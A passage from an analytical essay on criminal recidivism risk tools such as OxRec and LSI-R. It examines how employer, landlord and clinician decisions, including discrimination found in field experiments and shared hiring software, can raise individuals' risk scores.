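Each answer adds a coefficient, or weight, to the total inside the outer brackets. The term exp(x) means e raised to the power x. If the total is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the formula predicts that 44.5% of such people will stay free of conviction for two years. A positive total makes the exponent larger, which lowers that percentage and so raises the predicted risk. The 0.8604 is the scaling factor. The 0.0392 accounts for a question about immigrant status that the Dutch version omits. Immigrants had a lower estimated risk in the Swedish model, with a coefficient of −0.1275. The Dutch formula applies 30.75% of that coefficient to everyone, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants.

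For a man whose coefficients add up to −0.496, the outer brackets come to −0.535, and multiplying by 0.8604 gives −0.460. The exponent is exp(−0.460), or 0.63. Raising 0.4450 to the power 0.63 gives 0.60, so his estimated risk is 1 − 0.60, or 40%.

Now suppose that the probation worker records a drug problem, which has a coefficient of 0.571. There is no need to start again, because the formula can be rearranged to show the effect of one entry:

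new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)^exp(0.8604 × coefficient)

Here exp(0.8604 × 0.571) is 1.63, and 0.60 to the power 1.63 is 0.43. The man's chance of staying free of conviction has dropped from 60% to 43%, and his estimated risk has gone up from 40% to 57%. (The software that the Dutch probation services used departed from the published formula, so an actual assessment could have given a different number.)

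The Dutch version of OxRec classes a risk of any reoffending as low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50% and high above 50%. The drug entry has moved the man from medium to high. According to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, the probation worker explains the outcome in an advisory report that goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. In the validation sample, 40% of the prisoners in the high band did not reoffend within two years.

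The cut-offs between risk bands are also choices. In Sweden, the high-risk band for violence within two years started at 50%. The validation team found that the Swedish cut-offs would not be useful for a Dutch population with lower risks, so they chose new ones that put roughly similar shares of people in each band, rounded to the nearest 10%. The Dutch cut-off for high risk of violence is 30%, so a man with a 35% risk is rated medium risk in Sweden but high risk in the Netherlands.

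### What one entry is worth

The same entry has different effects on different people. Recording a drug problem raises a 20% risk of any reoffending to 31%, and a 60% risk to 78%. It moves released prisoners into a higher risk band if their risk would otherwise have been between about 20% and 30%, or between about 35% and 50%. A man whose risk would have been 10% goes up to 16%, which is still in the low band.

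Neighbourhood has a much smaller effect. Fazel and colleagues report in their 2022 defence of OxRec that each step up a ten-step scale of deprivation multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.03, compared with 1.5 for a drug use disorder. The 1.5 matches the drug coefficient for violent reoffending, 0.4117, so the two effects should be compared using the Dutch formula for violence, which has a scaling factor of 0.7644. In that formula, one more step of neighbourhood deprivation raises a released prisoner's predicted risk of violence from 20% to 20.4%, while a recorded drug use disorder raises it to 26%.

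One step on the neighbourhood deprivation scale has a negligible effect on the score. But if every step has the same effect, the nine steps from the least to the most deprived tenth raise the man's score from 20% to 24%, about six-tenths of the effect of the drug entry. The same nine steps would raise someone else's score from 28% to 33%, crossing the Dutch threshold for high risk. In 2016 the developers estimated that neighbourhood contributes less than 1% of the overall score. That seems fair for a move between similar areas, but it seems to understate the difference between the best-off and worst-off areas.

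Income probably has a modest effect too, since the validation team list it, with education, among the variables with lower weights. The rearranged formula gives the coefficient that an entry for employment, income or mental disorder needs to change someone's band. Moving a released prisoner from 40% to the 50% line for any reoffending takes a coefficient of about 0.35, a little over three-fifths of the drug entry's. Starting from 45% it takes 0.17, and from 48% only 0.07.

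This supports a point that van Eijk takes from Starr, that even a factor with little weight can make the difference between low and moderate risk, or between moderate and high. But a small coefficient does this only for people whose scores are already close to a cut-off, and most people stay in the same band. Critics who cite borderline cases should also report how many people score that close to a cut-off, which can't be worked out from the item's weight. If an agency gave judges the percentage without the band, the sudden jump would disappear, but the percentage would still include the employer's decision.

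In the Swedish data, 88% of people in the high band (a predicted risk of violence of 50% or more) had a drug or alcohol disorder diagnosed by a specialist, compared with 42% in the medium band and 20% in the low band. The weight the score gives the diagnosis explains only part of this difference, because people with addictions may also have longer criminal records or less work.

### One dismissal, several points

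So far each entry has changed alone, but one decision can change several. When the manager dismisses the porter, two LSI-R items change on the same day, because he is no longer "currently employed" and has now been "ever fired". He claims benefits, which counts as "reliance on social assistance". He falls behind with the rent and borrows from a cousin, so the assessor ticks "financial problems". In the autumn the landlord evicts him and he sleeps on the cousin's sofa, which most assessors would call unsatisfactory housing.

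One argument about shifts has therefore led to five points out of a possible 54. RISc has separate items for being unemployed, depending on others for income, financial problems, debts and lacking suitable accommodation, so the dismissal could change five answers there too. The manager's and the landlord's decisions both contributed to the score, and a man with savings or a patient landlord might have scored only two points.

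Some of the points are permanent. If the porter finds a job in the new year, he will count as "currently employed" again, but "ever fired" will stay on his form. The form lists that item among changeable needs, although, like a past conviction, it cannot change.

Counting related losses separately is not necessarily double counting if the aim is to predict reoffending. A man who has lost his job and home and become insolvent may well be a higher risk than one who has lost only his job, and a tool that counted only the job loss would score them the same. But simple addition ignores overlap between items. Five items that usually change together get five times the weight of one, even if the last four add no information. A reader who sees five problems on the form may also take them for five separate signs of trouble.

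OxRec estimates its weights jointly, which deals with part of this, but one event can still change several entries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joblessness and a drop to a lower income band each had a coefficient of 0.2. Starting from 40%, either one alone would bring a released prisoner to 45%, in the medium band, and both together would bring him to 51%, in the high band. That 51% might be accurate for people who are both jobless and poor, but the whole eleven-point rise would have come from one employer's decision.

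Several diagnoses from one clinician can also count separately. Fazel and colleagues (2016) recorded alcohol disorders, drug disorders and other mental disorders as separate entries, with personality disorders in the last category. They counted a drug or alcohol disorder even when the person had another psychiatric diagnosis, so a psychiatrist who diagnoses drug dependence and a personality disorder at one appointment changes two entries.

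### Needs against criminal history

Needs account for far more of an LS/CMI score than criminal history does. The tool simply adds up its 43 items: eight on criminal history, nine on education and employment, eight on alcohol and drugs, and 18 on family, leisure, companions, attitudes and antisocial behaviour. The average man in the Quebec study scored 20.7. Criminal history supplied 4.6 of those points, education and employment 4.5, and alcohol and drugs 3.4. Work, schooling and substance use together made up 38% of the average score, compared with 22% for criminal history.

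Average scores show where the points come from, but the spread of scores matters more for ranking people, because an item that everyone fails cannot separate one person from another. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, was 2.9 points for education and employment and 2.4 for criminal history. Differences in work and schooling could therefore move men up or down the ranking somewhat more than differences in their criminal records could. That gives considerable influence to a section in which employers and schools make many of the decisions, though the section also includes the men's own performance.

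The balance between criminal history and other factors differs from tool to tool. In the OASys Violence Predictor, social and economic factors can contribute at most 10 points in 100, which limits how much an employer's decision can affect the score. Only three of the 13 Dutch OxRec entries describe a person's crimes and punishment: a current violent offence, an earlier violent conviction, and time spent in custody. Seven cover education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental disorder. The other three are age, sex and marital status.

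The number of entries is a poor guide to their influence here too, because one static item in OxRec, sex, has a much larger effect than drug misuse. According to the Dutch inspectorate, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total for violent reoffending, while drug misuse adds 0.4117. If a man has a 20% risk of violent reoffending, a woman with the same other answers would have a risk of about 8%. The 2022 defence gives a smaller effect, a doubling of the rate for men, which would put her risk at about 12%, but this is still a larger effect than that of drug misuse.

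Criminal history also reflects institutional decisions. In the Swedish model, a *shorter* time in prison was associated with a higher risk of violence, so a judge who imposed a longer sentence would, all else being equal, lower the prisoner's estimated risk on release. That change would reflect the court's decision rather than the prisoner's character, just as the association with unemployment can reflect an employer's decision.

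Outsiders cannot do these sums for COMPAS because its owner, Equivant, does not disclose how it calculates the scores, but they can compare its results with those of simpler formulas. Van Dijck reports that COMPAS uses 137 inputs and describes an experiment in which a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions classified 66.8% of people correctly, against 65.4% for COMPAS. The extra inputs seem to add little accuracy overall. They could still matter a great deal to individuals, since two formulas can be right equally often and disagree about who is dangerous. A man with one old conviction and no job might be low risk under the two-item formula and medium risk under one that also scores unemployment.

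## How far do employers and landlords discriminate in the decisions that are later scored?

Ethnic groups can differ in schooling, experience and where they live, so a higher unemployment rate in one group does not prove that employers discriminate against it. To test for discrimination, researchers use invented applicants. In a correspondence test, they send employers or landlords matched applications that differ in one trait, often a name that most readers associate with a particular ethnic group, and compare the replies. They assign the trait at random, so if applications with it get fewer replies over thousands of applications, the trait is almost certainly the reason. In an in-person audit, trained testers with similar made-up histories apply in person.

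The method covers only part of what ends up on a risk form. Most tests record only an employer's first reply to an application for an advertised entry-level job, so they miss interviews and jobs found through friends. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, an IZA World of Labor review of meta-analyses, reports that ethnic discrimination appears almost to triple by the interview stage. It also notes that direct causal estimates of discrimination in layoffs are lacking. Because the applicants are fictitious and never hold a job they could lose, these tests bear on the LSI-R's item about current employment but hardly at all on "ever fired".

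### Race and a criminal record in Milwaukee

Nearly everyone with a risk score has a conviction or at least a criminal charge. The hiring experiment closest to their situation is still Pager's (2003) *The mark of a criminal record*. In 2001 she sent two pairs of 23-year-old students, one pair Black and one white, to apply in person for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. One member of each pair told employers that he had a felony conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute and had served 18 months in prison. The partners swapped roles each week so that one man's manner could not explain the result. The white pair approached 150 employers and the Black pair 200.

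Employers called back white testers 34% of the time when they had no record and 17% of the time when they had one. The figures for Black testers were 14% and 5%. Race and a record each had a statistically significant effect. A record seems to have reduced callbacks by a larger proportion for Black testers, but that difference was not significant in the full sample, and Black testers with a record received only ten callbacks out of 200.

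Real applicants with records might well do worse than Pager's testers, who were articulate, had their own transport and presented steady work histories that included a supervisory job. Wisconsin also had a law that let employers consider a conviction only if it closely related to the job. Some employers, however, preferred applicants with records. A cleaning company tried to put off the white tester without a record by warning him about the dirty work, then offered his partner, who presented one, the job on the spot. Pager also compared the audit with a survey of employers, whose answers vastly understated the barriers facing Black applicants and people with records. A probation officer who phones local firms to ask whether they would hire a client may therefore get misleading answers.

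Van Eijk describes a cycle in which employers exclude people with criminal records and the resulting unemployment raises their next risk score. Pager's results support the first step.

### Other tests of employers

The largest American experiment on race found a much smaller gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a white advantage of about 9%. In *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, Quillian, Pager and colleagues found an average white advantage of 36% across 24 earlier American experiments. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate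 less. Applicants in their experiment also heard back unusually often, which makes the same percentage-point gap smaller as a proportion.

Companies differed widely in how much they discriminated. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as very likely discriminators. In a follow-up reported by Michigan Public (2024), the researchers named 97 companies, the worst of which favoured white applicants by roughly 24%. Applicants who knew which firms to avoid could escape much of this discrimination, at least among large employers. But restaurants and general stores were overrepresented among the 23, and restaurant work was the most common kind of job in Pager's sample.

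European researchers mostly test for discrimination by ethnic origin. Across the experiments that IZA World of Labor summarises, most of them in Europe and North America, applicants from minority groups received 29% fewer positive replies on average, and applicants of Middle Eastern or North African descent received 41% fewer. Within Europe, Sweden is among the countries with the most ethnic discrimination in hiring, and the Netherlands is among those with the least. OxRec's developers estimated its weight for unemployment in Sweden. Dutch probation staff then used the tool in the Netherlands, where unemployment may less often reflect an employer's prejudice.

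IZA World of Labor reports, however, that discrimination against Black, Middle Eastern and North African applicants has increased in the Netherlands since 1985, while it has fallen in France from a very high level. Quillian and Lee analysed 90 studies from six countries, the oldest from 1969, and found no change on average, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

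Employers also react to psychiatric diagnoses. In the experiments that IZA World of Labor covers, applicants who disclosed a mental disability, such as autism or past depression, received 38% fewer positive replies. Some of these employers may have had a legitimate, job-related reason. On a tool such as OxRec, which includes both mental disorder and employment, a diagnosis can affect the risk score directly and also indirectly, if an employer learns of it and hires someone else.

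### Landlords

The racial gap in the rental market is about the same size as at large American employers. In *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market* (2021), Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins used a bot to answer online rental advertisements in 50 cities. It sent 25,428 inquiries, three for each listing, according to J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*. Property managers replied to 60% of inquiries under white names, 57.2% under Hispanic names and 54.4% under Black names, according to Inman's *Landlords more likely to respond to renters with white sounding names* (2021). Inquiries under white names therefore got about 10% more replies than those under Black names.

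Christensen and colleagues also looked up who eventually moved in, which few such experiments do. The discrimination they had measured by email predicted the race of the tenants, which suggests that renters don't fully overcome unanswered emails by writing to other landlords. They also found stronger discrimination, particularly against African Americans, in more segregated cities. If landlords keep a man out of better-off areas, his address can raise his OxRec score through the neighbourhood entry, although that entry has a small weight.

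Landlords also turn away people with convictions. For *Examining Housing Discrimination Across Race, Gender and Felony History*, testers telephoned landlords across the American Midwest and disclosed either a sexual or a drug offence. Both kinds of record greatly reduced their chances of getting an apartment. *Criminal History, Race, and Housing Type*, by Doyle, Boehme and Zhang, compared outcomes for applicants with several combinations of convictions, including one with a certificate of relief, an official document that can lift some of the legal restrictions that follow a conviction. The researchers found several sizeable differences, so a record may not have a single effect on housing.

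None of these experiments covers eviction, because the applicants are invented and never move in. To test whether landlords evict unfairly, researchers would have to compare real tenants who owe similar amounts of rent and see which of them landlords take to court. A count of evictions by race would mix landlords' choices with tenants' ability to pay. A correspondence test could help show whether landlords would discriminate against the kitchen porter who lost his job and then his flat when he looks for a new home, but not whether his old landlord would have given a white tenant another month.

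### Screening by software

Many employers now use software to screen applicants first, and when they buy it from the same vendor, one applicant can be rejected by all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each position, a model compared their play with that of current employees and either recommended them or did not. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at applicants the model had not recommended.

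Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Under American guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is statistically significant, so pymetrics passes when all positions are combined. But Bommasani and colleagues argue that the standard applies to each position separately. On that basis, 10.6% of the positions they could analyse failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The games did not use names or CVs, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from its models. But the applicants were real people who may have differed in relevant ways, so these gaps are weaker evidence of discrimination than gaps between matched applications would be.

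Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, a larger share than if the models' decisions were independent of each other. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

If employers share hiring software that repeatedly rejects the same people, those people will have longer gaps in their work history, and a later assessor may read the gaps as a need. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. That is a good answer to a claim about total unemployment, but it doesn't resolve the problem here because risk tools score individuals.

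It is unclear how often this happens to people on probation. Most of the applications to pymetrics were for white-collar jobs, and about an eighth were for jobs as labourers and material movers. Tenant screening can have a similar effect. If a landlord's software rejects people with a past eviction, one landlord's decision to evict helps cause another's refusal, and an assessor may eventually record the result as a housing problem.

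### What the law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American federal law against discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not criminal records. An applicant can still argue that a blanket ban on applicants with records excludes far more Black people than white people. This argument relies on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects. A 2025 executive order put that doctrine under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the consequences for employment law were still unclear.

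Some state and local rules go further, as Wisconsin's law did when Pager ran her test. Gorzig and Rho (2025) studied a policy that limited landlords' use of background checks, eviction history, income minimums and credit history. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates hiring software through bias audits, but employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers them. The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk by default.

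Rules that hide criminal records could lead employers to guess from an applicant's race whether they have one. Pager mentioned some evidence of this, but thought the overall benefits of hiding records might outweigh the harm. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) found smaller racial gaps in callbacks in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, certifications or background checks. A background check may therefore help a Black applicant with a clean record while shutting out anyone with a conviction. Most people with risk scores have convictions, so they have more to gain from hiding records than Black job-seekers in general do.

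### What else a work history reflects

These experiments isolate discrimination by matching applicants on everything except the characteristic being tested. Real applicants differ in other ways, so a defender of the tools can fairly say that a poor work history also reflects a person's skills, behaviour at work and efforts to find a job. Pager herself gave her testers favourable work histories to make them more competitive.

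Braun and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that employers respond to qualifications and not only to names. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements, randomly varying the applicants' names and credentials. A sales internship, or a combination of programming and data-analysis skills, substantially raised the callback rate.

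The same experiment also found discrimination, with everyone other than white men needing about 15% more applications, on average, to get the same number of callbacks. The extra credentials narrowed this gap, and may have closed it, in jobs where employers could rely on checkable criteria, but did not narrow it in jobs that depended more on personal judgement, such as management. *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* (Veit, Arnu and colleagues, 2021) found that in five European countries, signs of competence slightly improved applicants' chances but did not reduce ethnic discrimination.

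Differences in the jobs people eventually hold are harder to explain. Among American graduates in mid-career, Black men are 9.5 percentage points less likely than white men to work in the occupations that rely most on personal judgement. The gap is 7.7 points among those who studied the same fields as the invented applicants, so field of study may account for about a fifth of the difference. Braun and colleagues do not attribute the rest to employers, because workers' choices, their contacts and other differences in education also affect careers. They cite Hurst and colleagues, who attribute Black men's lower share of analytical work largely to differences in skill and to wage discrimination.

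But skill can partly depend on past hiring decisions. Braun and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Bohren and colleagues in which employers called back fewer inexperienced Black applicants. People who don't get a first job gain less experience, and the next employer can then reject them for inexperience, which looks like a fair reason. An assessor who records "poor work history" ten years later may be recording the person's own conduct, the effect of the first employer's prejudice, or both.

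### From a refusal to a risk score

A gap in callbacks differs from a gap in unemployment because most people apply for more than one job. The table takes the callback rates from the two experiments and assumes that everyone applies for 20 jobs, that one callback in five leads to a job, and that employers decide independently. The last assumption is reasonable for ordinary hiring. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 108 large companies, the pattern of rejections fitted independent decisions.

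| Applicants | Callback rate | Still without a job after 20 applications |
|---|---|---|
| White names, large employers (Kline and colleagues) | 25.1% | 36% |
| Black names, large employers | 23.0% | 39% |
| White testers with a record, Milwaukee (Pager) | 17% | 50% |
| Black testers with a record, Milwaukee | 5% | 82% |

Discrimination raises joblessness by three percentage points among Black applicants to the large employers, and by 32 points among Black applicants with records at the Milwaukee rates. In the invented regression formula used earlier, being out of work added ten percentage points to the estimated risk of a man with several convictions and a drug problem. If everyone in both groups were otherwise like him, discrimination would raise the Black group's average score by about 0.3 percentage points at the large employers' rates and by about three at the Milwaukee rates. Each man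 who was jobless because of the discrimination would get the full ten points.

The estimated effect depends heavily on which experiment best describes the people being scored. Kline and colleagues give far more precise estimates, but their applicants did not disclose criminal records. Pager's applicants did, but she tested only one city, in 2001, and the group that matters most here received very few callbacks. The true effect for people on probation today could lie well outside the range of these estimates.

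If employers also discriminate at interviews, the assumed one callback in five is too high for the Black applicants, and the gaps in joblessness would be wider. Persistence can help some people much more than others. After 60 applications, the gap at the large employers would shrink to between one and two points, while the Milwaukee gap would grow to 42. *Firing discrimination* cites work by Baert and colleagues in which applicants with foreign-sounding names did about as well as others in occupations where employers struggled to fill vacancies. The same man could therefore get a lower risk score in a town short of workers than in one with high unemployment.

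Researchers have rarely followed the same people from a refusal to a risk score, so they still rely on estimates like these for the size of the effect. Hiring software vendors may already hold some of the missing data. For four years, pymetrics recorded each applicant's applications and the resulting recommendations. If researchers could link such records to probation assessments, they could see how many people scored as unemployed had been turned down for work and how many had not applied.

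## How even-handed are the judgements of clinicians and assessors?

Clinicians and assessors affect risk scores more directly than employers and landlords, who rarely know that their decisions will end up on a risk form. A psychiatrist's diagnosis can be an item in its own right, and the assessor decides how to fill in every other item. These judgements are also harder to test, because it is harder for a researcher to present a psychiatrist with an invented patient than to send an employer an invented CV. Most studies compare how often clinicians diagnose a disorder in different groups, then try to work out whether the patients differ or the clinicians judge them differently.

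### Schizophrenia

Black Americans are about twice as likely as white Americans to have a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, combined 19 estimates and got an odds ratio of 2.07. (An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between groups, and for an uncommon condition 2 means roughly double the rate.) The estimates do not adjust for income or any other factor, and they vary widely between studies.

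The argument that clinicians misdiagnose schizophrenia mostly concerns patients with mood disorders. Severe depression and bipolar disorder can also cause hallucinations and delusions, so a clinician is supposed to rule them out before diagnosing schizophrenia. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) describes research by Strakowski and colleagues on 79 patients who, by expert consensus, had mood disorders. Assessors who knew the patients' race diagnosed schizophrenia and related disorders more often than experts who read transcripts of the same interviews with every clue to race removed. These assessors also recorded more of the classic psychotic symptoms in Black patients than in white patients, while the experts who read the transcripts did not.

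The 2018 study used records from clinics in New Jersey that had to screen all their outpatients for depression. Among patients with a diagnosis of schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) and 2 of 80 white patients (3%) screened positive for fairly severe depression. One would expect this difference if clinicians overlooked depression in Black patients. But the finding is based on ten people, and only half to two-thirds of people who score that high on the questionnaire have major depression.

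The gap in schizophrenia diagnosis between Black and white patients remains when clinicians use structured interviews, which make them ask set questions about each symptom. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) found an odds ratio of 2.43 in 41 studies of ordinary diagnosis and 1.77 in 14 studies that used structured interviews, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that misdiagnosis is not the whole explanation, but structured interviews may not remove the bias, since the assessors in Strakowski's study were using one.

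A survey that did not depend on who reaches a hospital provides better evidence of a real difference in illness. For *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025), clinicians gave structured interviews to a national household sample of 4,764 adults and found schizophrenia or a closely related disorder in 4.1% of Black adults and 1.2% of white adults. Adjusting for neighbourhood disadvantage reduced the odds ratio from 3.49 to 2.49, which was no longer statistically significant.

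Olfson told Psychiatric Times, in *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026), that neighbourhood inequities may explain "a meaningful portion" of the ethnoracial disparity in prevalence. The adjusted odds ratio is still large, at 2.49, but its confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 9.90, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one. NeuRA (2013) also reports evidence of a much higher risk of schizophrenia in Britain among Black Caribbean and Black African migrants and their descendants.

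Both explanations are probably partly right. Black Americans seem to have more psychotic illness, for reasons that may include poverty and discrimination, and some clinicians also mistake other conditions for it. Olfson holds roughly this view, and in the same interview he warns that clinicians too readily diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients who have symptoms of mood disorders or trauma.

A wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia would lower a man's score on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, leave his LS/CMI total unchanged and raise his OxRec estimate. Prejudice in diagnosis could therefore make him look safer or more dangerous, depending on which tool his jurisdiction uses.

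### Conduct disorder and personality disorder

Conduct disorder is a childhood diagnosis for persistent aggression and serious rule-breaking. The American diagnostic manual requires evidence of it before the age of 15 to diagnose an adult with antisocial personality disorder. Critics of the diagnosis suspect that clinicians interpret restlessness as defiance in Black children when they would attribute the same behaviour in white children to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

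American health records support them only in part. *Large-scale analysis reveals racial disparities in the prevalence of ADHD* (Shalaby, Sengupta and Williams, 2024) used a database covering 41 million Black and white patients. Clinicians had diagnosed conduct disorder, or the milder oppositional defiant disorder, in 0.55% of Black patients and 0.34% of white patients. They had diagnosed ADHD in 1.62% of Black patients and 2.18% of white patients. But the two groups' ages at ADHD diagnosis followed much the same pattern in childhood, before diagnoses surged among white adults. A good part of the ADHD gap is therefore unrelated to how clinicians classify restless children.

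*Racial disparities in the diagnosis of disruptive behavior disorders* (Savage, Saint-Hilaire and colleagues, 2024) examined 700,770 hospital discharges of children, adjusting for age, sex, insurance and the income of the child's area. Among children with either ADHD or a disruptive disorder (conduct or oppositional defiant disorder), Black children had 1.40 times the odds white children had of being diagnosed with the disruptive disorder. Among all the children, Black children had 1.05 times the odds of a disruptive disorder diagnosis and 0.80 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis. Dividing 1.05 by 0.80 gives 1.31, so most of the 1.40 comes from Black children being diagnosed with ADHD less often, and very little from extra diagnoses of disruptive disorders. The missing ADHD diagnoses might do more harm than the extra disruptive ones, since a child diagnosed with ADHD is more likely to get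 medication and help at school.

Neither study recorded what the children did, so neither can show that clinicians judged the same behaviour differently. *Prior Diagnoses and Age of Diagnosis in Children Later Diagnosed with Autism* reports a contrary result, that being white was associated with a 1.55 times higher likelihood of an earlier diagnosis of conduct disorder.

Personality disorder is the diagnosis that the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide counts against people, and clinicians seem to give it to Black patients less often than to white patients. *A systematic review of personality disorder, race and ethnicity* found that the odds ratio of a diagnosis for Black compared with white people was 0.28 in studies without a structured interview and 1.14 in studies with one. Three of the four studies without a structured interview were British and all those with one were American, so the difference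 between the two results may be due to country as much as method. Still, the 0.28 is a reason to doubt that psychiatric prejudice always adds points to Black people's scores.

### People without a diagnosis

Anyone who never sees a clinician has no diagnosis to score, like the undiagnosed drug users in OxRec's Swedish data. Unequal access to care therefore oddly protects some people from a higher score.

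Many people with alcohol use disorder have no diagnosis on record. *Comparison of Substance Use Disorder Diagnosis Rates From Electronic Health Record Data* compared the records of American veterans with their answers to a survey. Among Hispanic veterans, 17.7% met the criteria for alcohol use disorder, but only 7.6% had the diagnosis in their records, so at least ten in every hundred had the disorder without a recorded diagnosis. Among veterans aged 18 to 34, an important age group in criminal justice, the figures were 22.4% and 6.9%.

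White patients seem to receive more alcohol diagnoses than others. In *Race, Ethnicity, and Language Disparities in Alcohol and Drug Screening*, 6.8% of white patients had one, compared with 2.9% of Latino patients who preferred to speak Spanish, and every other group remained below white patients after adjustment. Clinics were more likely to screen the Spanish speakers than the white patients, so a lack of screening cannot explain the Spanish speakers' low figure. They may drink less, or clinicians may be slower to diagnose them after a positive screen. Recording habits also affect diagnosis rates. In *Prevalence of alcohol use disorders documented in electronic health records*, clinicians in one regional health system had recorded an alcohol use disorder in just 1.0% of all their patients.

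People with psychosis are least likely to get care in the poorest places. UChicago Medicine's *Social vulnerability linked with mental health and substance use disorders* describes research based on the same national survey that Anglin and colleagues used, extended to prisons, homeless shelters and state psychiatric hospitals. According to Prova Education, everyone whom the interviewers found to have a schizophrenia-type disorder in the least vulnerable areas was getting treatment, while 48% of those in the most vulnerable areas were not. Some of the untreated people may have been diagnosed years before, but many probably had no diagnosis on record.

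Missing diagnoses also distort the weights. When developers compare people with a recorded disorder to everyone else, the second group includes people with undiagnosed drinking problems. The weight then reflects having a problem severe enough, or a doctor attentive enough, to get a diagnosis. A probation officer who asks about drinking in an interview avoids this difficulty but must decide how much drinking is too much.

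### What the assessor has to decide

Some items leave an assessor little to decide. A clerk could look up whether a man has three previous convictions. Rating his housing "unsatisfactory" on the LSI-R takes more judgement. A kitchen porter who sleeps on his cousin's sofa has shelter and lives with a relative, but he has no tenancy, and two sensible officers could disagree about how to rate him.

Attitudes are even harder to judge. Tafrate and colleagues imagine an officer asking a client about a car he stole. The client says that the owner had left the engine running and someone was bound to take it. This sounds like an excuse for crime, an attitude that counts among the central eight. The officer replies that he seems to think he had a right to the car, and the client backs down, saying he knew it was wrong and can't keep doing stupid things. Tafrate and colleagues use the scene to warn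 officers against starting treatment in the middle of an assessment. It also shows how fragile the item is, because an officer who recorded only the first answer would have scored the client differently.

Professional training does not necessarily remove moral reactions. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* reports a survey of 151 Dutch forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who gave more importance to a sexual offender's lack of empathy for the victim than to factors that predict reoffending better. Research has not linked that lack of empathy to sexual reoffending. The experts were deciding for themselves what mattered, as assessors often must, rather than filling in a scored form with preset weights.

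The usual check is to have two people assess the same person separately. Tafrate and colleagues recommend that the two assessors agree at least 80% of the time. When Austin and colleagues ran this check on Pennsylvania prisoners in 2003, many of the LSI-R's 54 items fell below 80% agreement.

Eighty per cent agreement is also less demanding than it sounds, because two assessors can reach it by chance when an item applies to most people. Suppose nine prisoners in ten have a criminal friend. If two assessors each ticked that item at random for 90% of prisoners, they would both tick it 81% of the time and both leave it blank 1% of the time, so they would agree in 82% of cases. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two assessors agreed in 85% of cases, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82)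 / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor.

How much assessors' total scores differ depends on whether their disagreements cancel out. At 80% agreement on each of 54 items, two assessors would differ on about 11 of them. If each difference were independent and equally likely to go either way, their totals would typically be about three points apart. If one assessor were simply stricter, all 11 differences could go the same way, putting the totals 11 points apart. Random disagreement is unfair to individuals but does not shift group averages, whereas an assessor who is stricter with one ethnic group shifts that group's average. An agreement rate alone does not show whether disagreements are random or systematic.

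Clinicians also have trouble agreeing. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and found only fair agreement between the two kinds of interview. Both are serious illnesses with published criteria, so it would be surprising if officers agreed more when rating "attitude".

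### Experts hired by one side

The cleanest evidence that outside pressure can change a score comes from a 2013 experiment by Murrie and colleagues. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files on two standard risk instruments. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

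In-Mind's review of this research notes that the effect is larger on items that call for judgement, such as attitudes or mental state, but that researchers can still measure it on tools made up entirely of static factors. The second finding is more surprising, since the number of a man's past offences should not depend on who pays the person counting them. The experts need not be dishonest, because files are long and contradictory, and a reader who expects to find a dangerous man will probably resolve doubtful entries to fit that expectation.

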